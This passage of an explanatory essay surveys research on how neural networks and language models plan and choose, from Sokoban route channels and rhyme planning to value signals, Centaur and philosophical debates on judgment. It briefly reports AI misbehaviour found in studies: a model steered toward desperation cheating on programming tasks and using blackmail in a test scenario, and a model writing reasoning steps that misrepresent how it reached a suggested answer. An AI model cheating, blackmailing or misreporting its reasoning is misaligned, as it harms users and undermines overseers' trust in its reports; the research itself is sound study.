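Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, give a much more detailed account of how a network plans. Their network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes every box onto a target on a grid. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck. The network learned from reward alone, and nobody gave it a model of the game or a planning program.

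For each direction, the network has several grids of activations, with one number for each square of the puzzle. A high number in a "right" grid means that the network will later push a box to the right from that square. The network builds these routes as follows:

1. It marks short pieces of route beside the boxes and the targets.
2. It extends them square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and prefers straight lines to turns.
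3. If a piece of route runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it, which leaves room for another route.
4. If two routes compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

A simplified calculation shows how the last step can turn a small lead into a decision. Suppose a route going down has a strength of 0.52 and a route going right has 0.50. In each round, the leading route gains the difference between the two strengths and the other loses it. The strengths become 0.54 and 0.48, then 0.60 and 0.42, then 0.78 and 0.24.

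The network depends on these routes. Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what the route grids had carried over from earlier steps, and the network's success rate at solving puzzles fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to its other grids lowered the rate by only 10.5%. There were more route grids than other grids, but erasing only as many route grids as there were other grids still lowered the rate by 41.3%. When they altered the grids for box movements to favour a different action, the network took that action 86.3% of the time.

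A person might solve Sokoban in a broadly similar way, by tracing a box's route back from its target and giving up on routes that hit a wall. In earlier work by Arthur Guez and colleagues, giving this type of network extra time to process the first position repeatedly before moving raised its success rate by 4.7%. The people searching mazes also seemed to think longer when they planned further ahead.

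But the network extends routes all over the board at once, using the same local rules everywhere. It doesn't have to finish one plan before considering another, and it doesn't list complete plans and score each one. This is more like the race between nests in an ant colony.

The network usually takes short routes without comparing their lengths, even though training took away 0.1 points for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the strength of a route does not represent its length. Short routes usually win because they connect a box to its target sooner, and the researchers used this knowledge to make the network take the longer of two routes. "It prefers shorter routes" is therefore a good description of what the network chooses, but not of how it chooses.

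Taufeeque and colleagues present their network as an example of a mesa-optimizer, the kind of learned searcher that Hubinger and colleagues described. The network searches for routes, and its parameters contain part of a model of how each push changes a box's position. So the forecasting claim holds for this network, but the way it compares routes gives little support to the same-process claim.

### Does a language model plan its rhymes?

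Language models write text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A model could therefore write the second line of a rhyming couplet by improvising and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads up to it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses rhymes. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it", and the model had activations representing "rabbit" and "habit" before it wrote any of the second line. It normally ended that line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the activations for "rabbit", it ended with "habit" instead. The model had apparently represented possible endings in advance, and the representation affected which one it wrote. Anthropic acknowledges that its method reveals only part of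 what happens inside the model.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a model has planned a word only if an early representation of it also influences the words that lead up to it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested for this by steering models towards different rhymes and checking how soon the new line departed from the original. Steering changed the earlier words more than ordinary random variation did in models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion.

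The evidence on other models conflicts. *What's the plan?* (2026), which also used steering, reports signs of planning in 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examined three families of models, and in all three a probe at the end of the first line could identify the coming rhyme. But patching the activations there had a substantial effect in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others kept relying on the last word of the first line, which they could still access while writing the second.

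Different methods may explain part of this conflict. Steering shows that a model can respond to a signal when researchers strengthen it, while patching tests whether the model depends on the signal at its normal strength. A model might respond when researchers strengthen its signal for "rabbit" but still usually find rhymes by using the earlier text.

### Signals of likely success

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) searched language models for something like the value function in Sutton's common model. They trained a probe to predict, before a model began its answer, whether the answer would be correct. The probe worked about as well with less than 1% of a layer's activations as with all of them. They call the corresponding units "value neurons", after brain cells whose activity follows the value of an option.

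The early predictions were modestly accurate. Given one question that a model went on to answer correctly and another that it got wrong, the probe scored the first higher 67% of the time, on average across four models and two tests. Chance is 50%, and using only the length of the question gave 62%. Predictions made at the end of an answer were more accurate.

Xu and colleagues then took one layer of a model and set to zero the 1% of its units that mattered most to the probe.

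| Test | Type | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500 | Mathematical reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Mathematical reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Science reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Recalling facts | 42.6% | 46.2% |
| EntityQuestions | Recalling facts | 27.2% | 24.2% |

Removing the same number of random units left the MATH500 score at 77.0%. But Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because some of the chosen units may have unusually large activations, and removing those could disrupt reasoning whether or not they represent value. Even if the units do represent value, the experiment doesn't show that the model uses them to compare options.

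Xu and colleagues also found "dopamine neurons", which track changes in the chance of success, such as a rise from 40% to 80% after one paragraph of a solution. The researchers had models write four versions of each next paragraph and used a probe of these units to pick the best. Average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% with random picks. The models evidently contained information useful for choosing, but a separate program compared the versions.

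### What a model does with such a signal

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) tested how a value signal affects what the language model Qwen3-8B does. They used conversations in which a player had to rewrite paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash. They averaged the model's activations just before and just after a paragraph satisfied the rule, then subtracted the "before" average from the "after" average. This gave them a direction in the model's activations, which they call the value axis.

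The axis came from this simple game, but it also tracked the model's progress in mathematics and programming. In competition mathematics, the model's position on the axis was lower in attempts where it wrote phrases such as "Wait" and changed course, and the position dropped sharply just before the change. In programming, the position was usually higher for correct code than for code with errors.

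Steering showed that the axis affects what the model does. When Jiang and colleagues pushed the activations towards high value, the model changed course less often and was more likely to predict that its answer would be right. Pushing them towards low value had the opposite effects.

This is like a simple form of satisficing, in which someone carries on while things seem to be going well and tries something else when they don't. The model needs an estimate of how the current attempt is going, but not a value for each alternative.

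Another test suggests that the axis does not supply those values. Jiang and colleagues gave the model a list of items, such as a dolphin, broccoli, a bolt cutter and an accordion, and asked which stood out most. They steered the activations at one item's word in the user's message to raise or lower its value on the axis. If the model had been comparing the items by that value, raising it should have made the model pick the item more often. Instead, the model picked the item most often, about 38% of the time, when there was almost no steering, and less often when they steered strongly in either direction.

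Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis represents the model's confidence in what it is doing, not the appeal of an option. They built a second axis by comparing paragraphs written before and after the player first received approval. When they raised an item on this axis, the model picked it 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. The second axis may be closer to a common currency, but the effect is small and they tested it only on simple choices between words.

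Training a preference into the model gave a similar result. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model to prefer a particular word, which they then picked 88% of the time, up from 27%. When the researchers placed each option in the model's answer, the preferred word scored highest on the value axis only 36.2% of the time, up from 21%. Most of the learned preference therefore probably works through something other than the value axis.

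The signal can also be misleading. When Jiang and colleagues told these models to use their preferred word in variable names, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they did when steered towards high value. A variable's name doesn't affect whether a program works, so the models' apparent confidence had risen for no good reason.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

Some networks use no general procedure even for problems that seem to need one. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2025), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that language models can do arithmetic by combining many heuristics. When a model adds 46 and 37, for example, one heuristic might favour answers from 80 to 89, while another favours answers that end in 3. Only 83 satisfies both, although neither heuristic carries out the addition.

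Arithmetic isn't a choice between actions, so this result isn't direct evidence against the forecasting claim. But it shows how a network could make good choices by combining many rules that each respond to some feature of the situation. Other networks have learned recognisable algorithms for simpler kinds of arithmetic, so a result from one network may not hold for another that performs a similar task.

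One network can also use both approaches. Leela's network may find a winning sacrifice in one position by looking ahead, but reject an equally good sacrifice in another because it has learned to play safe.

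## Do language models choose as people do?

Language models first learn by predicting human writing, which contains many decisions and the reasons people gave for them. This makes them the machines most likely to choose as people do. Sutton's complaint that these models only mimic people suggests a test of whether they make the same choices as people, as a good mimic should.

### Three pairs of gambles

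In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models and 360 people in the United States the same three pairs of gambles. Each pair came in two versions, one in which the chooser could win the money and one in which the chooser could lose it. The last two columns of the table give the choices of a *payoff maximiser*, which always picks the option with the better average result.

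| Option A (average) | Option B (average) | Maximiser, if winning | Maximiser, if losing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33% chance of $100 ($33.00) | 34% chance of $96 ($32.64) | A | B |
| 80% chance of $5,000 ($4,000) | $3,500 for certain ($3,500) | A | B |
| 10% chance of $7 ($0.70) | 20% chance of $4 ($0.80) | B | A |

Ge and colleagues also varied the order of the options. Some versions stated the probabilities, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble instead. For each version, they recorded how often each model and the people as a group picked a given option, then calculated correlations between these rates. A correlation of 1 means two choosers' rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

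The models fell into two groups. *Reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, chose much like the payoff maximiser. The three leading ones, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with it at 0.86 to 1. The leading conversational models, which are built for ordinary dialogue, correlated with it at below 0.5, and people at only 0.14. No leading model chose much like people. The highest correlation with people was 0.42, for the conversational model Claude Haiku 4.5.

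The figure of 0.14 is a poor guide to how people choose in general, because Ge and colleagues picked gambles on which people tend to depart from maximising. Maximising expected payoff is also just one way to maximise expected utility. If the utility of winning some money is the square root of the amount, the certain $3,500 is worth 59.2 and the 80% chance of $5,000 is worth 56.6, so a cautious person who takes the certain money can still be maximising expected utility.

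Mathematical training seemed to explain the difference between the two groups of models. The general version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, behaved like the conversational models, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning models. This makes sense, because finding the maximiser's choice in the second pair takes a single multiplication. A model that has learned to multiply a percentage by the amount next to it will choose like the courier's expected-time calculator.

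Replacing stated probabilities with lists of past payoffs provides better evidence about process, because it shows how each chooser responds to a change. People chose more like the maximiser when they saw the lists, while conversational models chose much less like it. If both used the same procedure, we would expect the change to shift both in the same direction. Conversational models were also more sensitive than people to the order of the options and to whether the gamble involved gains or losses. However, the correlation between their choices and people's rose when they saw the lists, so the evidence is mixed.

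### A model trained on people's choices

Researchers can also train a language model directly on human choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, Centaur. The researchers wrote out 160 psychological experiments as text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants, and further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on that text.

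Binz and colleagues kept a tenth of the participants out of Centaur's training data, then had it predict each of their choices from the instructions and everything the person had done so far. The geometric average of the probability it gave to the choice the person actually made was about 64%, compared with 57% for specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

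It also did well in some experiments unlike those in its training. One had three options, while the most similar training experiments had two. Another tested logical reasoning, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately left out of the training data.

Two other results seem relevant to how Centaur chooses. In a task that distinguishes model-free from model-based choice, some people relied on one, some on the other and some on a mixture, and simulated runs of Centaur varied in much the same way. A statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty also accounted for 87% of the variation in people's response times, compared with 77% for one based on the specialised models.

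But Centaur itself takes the same time to respond to every choice, however hard, as Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Even Wrong*. It can predict a person's hesitation without doing whatever causes it.

### Why prediction isn't enough

Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like that person. Suppose a courier takes the bridge for 50 days, notices that it has become slower, and takes the tunnel for the next 50. The rule "the same as yesterday" correctly predicts 98 of the courier's last 99 choices. But a simulated courier that starts with the bridge and follows this rule will never switch to the tunnel.

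Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with Centaur in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. They used a task in which the better of two options became the worse one halfway through. Centaur predicted the choices of a simulated learner better than Llama did. But when it made all the choices itself, it adapted less well than Llama, and in some runs it never switched.

In another task, people explore more when they have more choices left, because they have more time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur explored much as people do in this task, but Namazova and colleagues found that it did not explore more when it had more choices left. In a card-sorting test that was not part of its training, Centaur made many more errors than people.

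In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) replaced the instructions for four experiments with an order to choose J every time. Centaur still predicted the participants' choices better than the specialised models did. In two of the four experiments, it did so even when given only the sequence of choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices.

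The result with the false instruction is less damaging to Centaur than it may seem. The text still included the participants' earlier choices, which clearly didn't follow the order to choose J, so ignoring the order could improve predictions. Centaur also predicted best with the original instructions. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, thought the study had shifted the burden of proof without refuting the wider programme. The success with choice sequences alone is more damaging, because a system can't be weighing options if it has no information about what they are.

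Orr and colleagues object more generally that Centaur's success with real people doesn't explain why they choose as they do. An existing theory of human thought rules some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur's training method could fit data from imaginary people with such memories just as readily. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) similarly objects that the model lacks the most basic limits of human thought. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's short-term memory was very different from a person's in tests by Bowers and colleagues.

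Even a perfect predictor could work differently from the thing it predicts. Namazova and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. AlphaFold is still very useful, and Centaur could be too. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) used participants simulated by Centaur to develop theories of choice, and reports that such theories can also apply to people.

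Ge and colleagues had the same difficulty when they fitted two versions of prospect theory to their data. Both fitted about equally well, but they produced different estimates of people's attitude to risk, where 1 is neutral. One estimate was 0.87, almost the same as for most language models, and the other was 0.04, which means extreme caution. Good predictions from Centaur can't establish that it chooses for the same reasons as people, because two formulas can predict people's choices equally well and still differ this much on what drives them.

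### Do models have settled preferences?

The payoff maximiser provides a standard answer for each pair of gambles, but many choices have no such answer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences in these cases. They had 23 models pick one outcome from each of a series of pairs, drawn from 500 outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then tried to fit a utility to each outcome.

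Larger models were more consistent. One measure was how often preferences among three outcomes formed a circle, like the fruit trader's preferences among apple, banana and carrot. Three outcomes make three pairs, and the answers can combine in eight ways, two of which are circular. A model that answered at random would therefore produce circles 25% of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

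The largest models' preferences among lotteries were also closer to what expected utility theory predicts. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, these models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Some of the preferences may have come from the way the researchers asked the questions. Mazeika and colleagues inferred that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparisons between countries but let the model answer "no preference", which it did every time. When they removed that option, the unequal values returned.

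A forced choice makes a chooser appear to satisfy the completeness axiom, because the chooser can't decline to rank the options. Khan and colleagues interpret "no preference" as valuing the options equally, but it could also indicate a preferential gap, like the doctor's between the hospital and the ship. Adding one life to one side could help distinguish the two, as the extra $1,000 a year did for the doctor.

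Khan and colleagues also found that small changes in a survey's format, such as reversing the order of the answer options, often changed models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. So a ranking that fits a model's answers in one format may not fit them in another. People also respond to wording, as Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem shows, so this instability alone doesn't make models unlike people.

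Later studies disagree about how consistent models are even within one format. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to seven models' choices, and the rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices on average. It also reports a gap between the rankings and the models' behaviour. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models rarely had circular preferences, but they often broke a rule that people and slime moulds also break: adding an irrelevant option shouldn't change the choice between the others.

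*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) used a stricter test. Suppose a model has a single ranking and is inconsistent only because of random noise. If it picks curry over soup 80% of the time, and soup over salad 80% of the time, it should pick curry over salad at least 80% of the time. The models tested broke this rule more often than chance could explain.

A model could do so by switching between rankings. Suppose it uses these three:

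| Ranking, best first | How often the model uses it |
| --- | --- |
| Curry, soup, salad | 60% |
| Salad, curry, soup | 20% |
| Soup, salad, curry | 20% |

This model picks curry over soup 80% of the time and soup over salad 80% of the time, but curry over salad only 60% of the time. Its majority choices never form a circle, so a test that looks only for circles would miss the problem. This may partly explain why the studies disagree.

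The evidence for multiple rankings is mixed. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested each of five models on 12 sets of moral problems. A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 results, and there was little evidence that the models switched between several rankings. No model was consistent across all 12 sets.

For language models, the description claim is often a good approximation as long as the questions keep the same form. It is a much less reliable guide to what a model will do when someone asks in another way or when the model has to act on its supposed preferences.

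### Is written reasoning the weighing itself?

A reasoning model may write several paragraphs comparing its options before it answers. This looks like deliberation, and it can affect the answer, because a language model takes in everything it has written so far when it chooses the next token. Anything it writes after the answer can't have helped produce it.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied how writing down a forecast affects a choice. Four models had to decide whether patients had an illness, or defer the decision. The researchers separately asked each model how likely the illness was, then looked for a set of costs that would explain its decisions.

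For example, suppose a missed illness costs 5, a false alarm costs 1 and deferring costs 0.5. If the chance of illness is 30%, the expected costs are:

- diagnosing the illness: 0.7 × 1 = 0.7
- ruling it out: 0.3 × 5 = 1.5
- deferring: 0.5

A model with these costs should defer. At 60%, diagnosing the illness would cost only 0.4, so it should do that instead.

The best-fitting costs explained 61% to 82% of each model's decisions. Some of that fit was easy to achieve, because some models almost always deferred in some of the tests, and a very low cost of deferring would explain that. When Yamin and colleagues added the model's own estimate of the probability to the question, the best-fitting costs explained 85% to 100%. For one version of GPT-5, the share rose from 75% to 100%.

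Having the forecast in writing evidently helped the models choose more consistently. It also changed the penalties that best explained their decisions, making the penalty for deferring relatively larger. The written number therefore changed how the models chose, rather than simply revealing a calculation they were already making.

Yamin and colleagues also asked the models how much worse they would treat a missed illness than a false alarm. The answers matched only 24% to 60% of the models' decisions, and all the models tended to state a larger difference than their decisions showed. This is good evidence that models describe their own priorities badly, but weaker evidence about reasoning written before a choice, because the researchers asked this question separately.

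In their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues compared the model's written reasoning with its internal computation. For an easy calculation, the written steps matched the internal ones. For a harder one, the researchers suggested an answer, and the model worked backwards from it to find an intermediate value that would lead there, but wrote out the steps as if it had calculated forwards.

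Asking for reasons can also change a choice without improving it. Khan and colleagues had models compare job applicants' cover letters, and asking for reasons first significantly changed the ratings on three of the six cultural traits they studied. Ge and colleagues found that a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models closer to the payoff maximiser, but a mathematical explanation often left them further from it than the one-sentence explanation did. They didn't control whether a model explained its choice before or after making it, so some of these explanations may not have affected the choice.

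In late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. A model that writes no reasoning may therefore still have compared its options, as Leela's chess network does within a single pass. Written reasoning can be part of how a model weighs its options, but researchers can't assume that it includes every comparison the model made, or that every comparison it includes affected the choice.

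### Closer to people or to the textbook?

More capable models could become more like people, since they have learned more from human writing, or more like the textbook payoff maximiser, since they make fewer mistakes. Ge and colleagues found that larger open models generally resembled both more than smaller ones did. This is possible because people and the maximiser sometimes make the same choice, and a small model may choose too erratically to resemble either. Training in mathematics brought models much closer to the maximiser and usually took them slightly further from people.

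Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' choices between money now and money later fitted *hyperbolic discounting*, a pattern common in people, better than smaller models' choices did. For example, a hyperbolic discounter might divide each sum by 1 + 0.1 × the number of months it has to wait. Then $1,150 in two months is worth $958 today, so it takes $1,000 now instead. But if both payments are a year further away, the $1,000 is worth $455 today and the $1,150 is worth $479, so it plans to wait for the larger sum, then switches to the $1,000 once the year has passed.

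In the textbook version of discounting, value falls by the same proportion every month, so the passing of time alone never reverses a preference. The larger models ranked outcomes more consistently, but they also discounted the future more as humans do, which can make choices inconsistent over time.

On balance, as models have become more capable, their choices have come to resemble the textbook maximiser's more than people's. The evidence is strongest for reasoning models and simple gambles, though it comes from only three pairs of gambles and from models that newer ones have since overtaken. It shows what the models choose, but is consistent with several accounts of how they choose. The gambles also gave the models a list of options and either the probabilities or a record of past payoffs. A person deciding whether to change careers has to work out what the options are, what each might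 lead to and how much those results matter before they can multiply probabilities by values.

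## Does choosing take more than calculation?

Some critics of AI think calculation can never settle what matters to a chooser. They believe a machine could match people's results in every case without choosing anything. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought machines lack judgment. The philosopher Charles Taylor argues that human choice also involves asking which desires are worth having, and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio holds that good practical choice depends on feeling.

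### Deciding and choosing

In the 1960s, Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning users' statements into questions. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, recounts that Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. Weizenbaum's 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, separates *deciding*, which a program can do by following a procedure, from *choosing*, which requires judgment.

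John McCarthy, a founder of AI, reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeated that he could see no limit to how intelligent a computer might become. But he argued that a computer's experience of the world would always differ from a person's, so its intelligence would remain alien to some human affairs. A computer might reach correct decisions in court cases or psychiatry, but he thought nobody should accept the grounds for those decisions.

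His main objection to computer psychotherapy was that patients would learn to see themselves as objects. That is a reason not to use such a machine even if it chooses treatments well, so it doesn't show that the machine lacks anything it needs to choose.

Weizenbaum denied that computers have judgment on the grounds that a decision reached by logic alone is a calculation with only one possible outcome (quoted in *Judging Computation*, Berry, 2024). This is a weak reason. A language model can pick its next word partly at random, which gives it many possible outcomes, but nobody would call the randomness judgment. And a wise judge who heard the same case twice would presumably give the same verdict.

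Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, complained that Weizenbaum says a lot about calculation and its defects but almost nothing about what judgment, his alternative, is. Angus's own discussion suggests that judgment might be a sense of what to count. Arithmetic can't tell us whether to add three apples to two oranges. Someone first has to treat them all as pieces of fruit, and whether that makes sense depends on what the sum is for.

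But a machine may be able to do this too. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, agreed that computers of the time clearly lacked people's grasp of context, and gave puns as an example. Language models now handle many such cases by calculation.

### Which desires are worth having

Taylor's idea of *strong evaluation* first appeared in a 1976 paper, according to *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*. Suppose someone is hungry but also wants to swim, and can't do both at once, so they pick the one they want more. Taylor calls a person who only chooses this way a simple weigher. A strong evaluator might want to humiliate a colleague but decide against it because the desire is petty. More time would remove the conflict between lunch and swimming, but the desire to humiliate the colleague would be petty even if acting on it had no drawbacks.

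The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had already argued that people differ from other animals because they can want to have, or not to have, particular desires. In Due Course's *Charles Taylor* describes strong evaluation as one step beyond this. A smoker who wants to lose the craving because cigarettes are expensive has a desire about a desire but is only weighing costs, while one who finds the craving degrading is evaluating it strongly.

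Taylor argued against the view that people stand out mainly for their power to plan. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) quotes Taylor's description of this view, on which we choose well when we can lay out the possibilities and calculate their value, probability and cost. If that is right, a machine that calculated more would be a better chooser.

A defender of the calculating view could answer that pettiness lowers the utility of revenge. If we give revenge a utility of −100, the person who rejects it maximises utility after all. This answer works for the description claim. But the number records the verdict without the reasons for it, and someone who reconsiders those reasons might come to see revenge as standing up to a bully and change the number.

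How a chooser gets its numbers is a question that much of AI research has skipped, according to Pollock, in *Evaluative Cognition*. Pollock treats evaluation as a task that both people and machines could perform, and asks how either could store the results. If 150 simple features of a situation matter to a chooser, he estimates that a ranking of all their combinations would need at least 2³⁰⁰ entries, more than there are particles in the universe. If the chooser stores a number for each feature and adds them up, it needs only about 300 entries, plus some exceptions. (Vanilla ice cream is worth less right after a dill pickle.)

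This makes part of evaluation look like ordinary computation. But a simple weigher could store its likes in the same way, and Taylor asks which likes it ought to have.

A language model can write a fluent paragraph about why spite is petty. This is little evidence that it evaluates strongly, because models often describe their own priorities inaccurately, as the study of medical decisions found. People also condemn spite and still act on it. Better evidence would come from a system that changed what it pursued after finding a reason to think less of its goal.

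Strong evaluation seems more important for choosing how to live than for choosing a route. *Human agents as strong evaluators* discusses Taylor's claim that a person without any strong evaluations would suffer an identity crisis. He may be right about people, but a chess program finds good moves without having an identity.

### Elliot

Damasio's argument is about competence, so evidence can test it more directly. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he describes a patient, Elliot, who had been a good husband, father and businessman. Surgeons removed a tumour from behind his forehead, along with damaged tissue in the lower middle part of his frontal lobes. Afterwards, Elliot could spend an afternoon considering whether to sort documents by date, size or subject. He lost his job, put his savings into bad ventures and went bankrupt.

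Yet Elliot did well on tests of intelligence and memory. When Damasio's team described social problems to him, he could list possible actions and say what each would probably lead to. After one such session he remarked, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" He also said that things that had once moved him no longer did.

Damasio proposed that feelings help people choose by marking options as good or bad. When an option resembles one that turned out badly before, the body reacts, perhaps with a tight stomach, and the person drops the option or looks at it more carefully. Damasio calls these reactions *somatic markers*. They reduce the number of options a person has to reason about, but they don't replace reasoning. Without them, someone like Elliot could forecast well and still fail to choose.

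One patient's case can't establish this, since brain damage rarely affects only one ability. So Damasio, Antoine Bechara and their colleagues at the University of Iowa designed an experiment.

### The Iowa gambling task

Players get $2,000 in play money and turn over cards one at a time from four decks. Every card wins something, but some also carry a loss. The players don't know how the decks differ or that the game ends after 100 cards.

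| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players usually try all four decks, prefer A and B at first, and then move to C and D. Patients with damage like Elliot's tended to keep choosing A and B.

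In 1997, Bechara and colleagues measured how much ten healthy players and six patients sweated before each choice, and repeatedly stopped the game to ask what they knew about it. The healthy players began to sweat more when about to choose from a bad deck, and began to avoid those decks, before they could explain what was wrong with them. Three of them never worked out the explanation but still chose well. The patients did not sweat more before risky choices, and three of them chose badly even after working out which decks were bad.

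Bechara and colleagues concluded that bodily reactions guide people before they know the best strategy. Tiago Maia and James McClelland doubted this because the original questions were so general that players could easily have left out things they knew. In 2004, they repeated the game with 20 healthy players and asked more specific questions, such as how good each deck was and what it would return on average. When players were choosing well, they could nearly always report enough to justify their choices.

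This removes the main evidence that people's bodies reacted to the bad decks before they knew the decks were bad. Feeling may still play a part, since a person can know that a deck is bad and also feel uneasy about it. Bechara and colleagues replied that their theory never required the markers to work without conscious knowledge.

Maia and McClelland offered another explanation for the patients' choices. The bad decks pay more at first and their losses come later, so players have to give up an early preference. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this in 2005 by rearranging the cards so that the bad decks showed their losses early. Patients with this kind of damage then did about as well as healthy players. Their difficulty may therefore be in revising a preference rather than in choosing without feeling.

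A simple machine can also learn the game without a body. Suppose it keeps a score for each deck, starting from zero, and moves the score a tenth of the way towards each result. After nine wins and then the big loss, deck B has a score of about −60. After the same sequence, deck D has a score of about +8, so the machine would prefer D. The score does part of what Damasio thinks feeling does, because it lets past results guide the next choice. So even if people need feelings to choose well, other choosers may only need something that does this job.

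### Emotion-like signals in AI models

Some AI models may have something closer to emotion than a running score. In 2025, Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire, scored from 20 to 80. GPT-4 scored about 31 normally and about 68 after reading accounts of traumatic events. This shows a change in the model's answers, which we would expect from any system that continues a text in the same mood.

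*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic studied the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write stories about characters who felt particular emotions, and used its activations to find a direction for each emotion. When they pushed the activations towards desperation, the model became more likely to cheat on programming tasks and to use blackmail in a test scenario. Pushing them towards some positive emotions while the model read about an activity made it more likely to prefer that activity.

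These signals therefore affect choices, as the value signals in other models do. But they don't show that the model feels anything. It learned from stories in which desperate people cut corners, and it may be reproducing that pattern in its own next action. The signals also don't show that a machine needs them to choose well, since chess programs reached grandmaster level without being given emotions. They are poor evidence for Damasio's theory because the model has no body whose reactions it could sense.

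### If it does the same job

*Functionalism* is the view that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it causes. Pain, for example, is the state that injury normally produces and that makes a creature cry out and pull away, whether its nerves are made of cells or something else. A functionalist would say that a system is weighing reasons if considerations for and against an option affect whether it takes that option in the way that reasons affect a person's choice.

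Moor answers Weizenbaum by distinguishing a narrow sense of making a decision, which covers simply picking a card, from a broad sense that also includes finding and evaluating the options. He argues that Arthur Samuel's early program for playing draughts (checkers) made decisions in the broad sense. The program looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula and picked a move. By playing many games, it also learned how much weight to give each part of the formula.

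Some people object that deciding has to be conscious. Moor replies that drivers in heavy traffic make complicated decisions while thinking about something else. Others object that a computer doesn't decide anything itself, because people are using it to decide. But people also use a president to make decisions, and the president still decides.

For a functionalist, a system weighs reasons only if something inside it plays the role of a reason, so the right behaviour isn't enough. A giant lookup table could give the same answers as Samuel's program without containing anything that plays that role. A functionalist therefore needs evidence that internal states affect the choice, such as the finding that Leela's chess network changed its choice when researchers changed its signals for a future move.

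A well-known weakness of functionalism is that someone has to say how detailed the role is. Moor notes that Samuel's program chose as people do if we mean that it looked ahead, but not if we mean that it scored positions with a formula. Both answers are correct. So functionalism can support the claim that a machine weighs reasons, but gives little support to the same-process claim, which is about the detailed steps.

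The philosopher John Searle objected that a system could play the right role without understanding anything. For example, a person who knows no Chinese could answer questions in Chinese by following a large enough rulebook. Functionalists usually reply that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand. Whoever is right, the answers would be equally good, so Searle's argument doesn't limit how well a machine can choose.

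### Goals as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett put less weight on a system's inner workings. He pointed out that we could predict a chess program's moves by tracing its electronics or studying its design, but it is usually much easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and then ask what it should do. If it can safely take a queen, it probably will. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. On his view, a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as though it had them.

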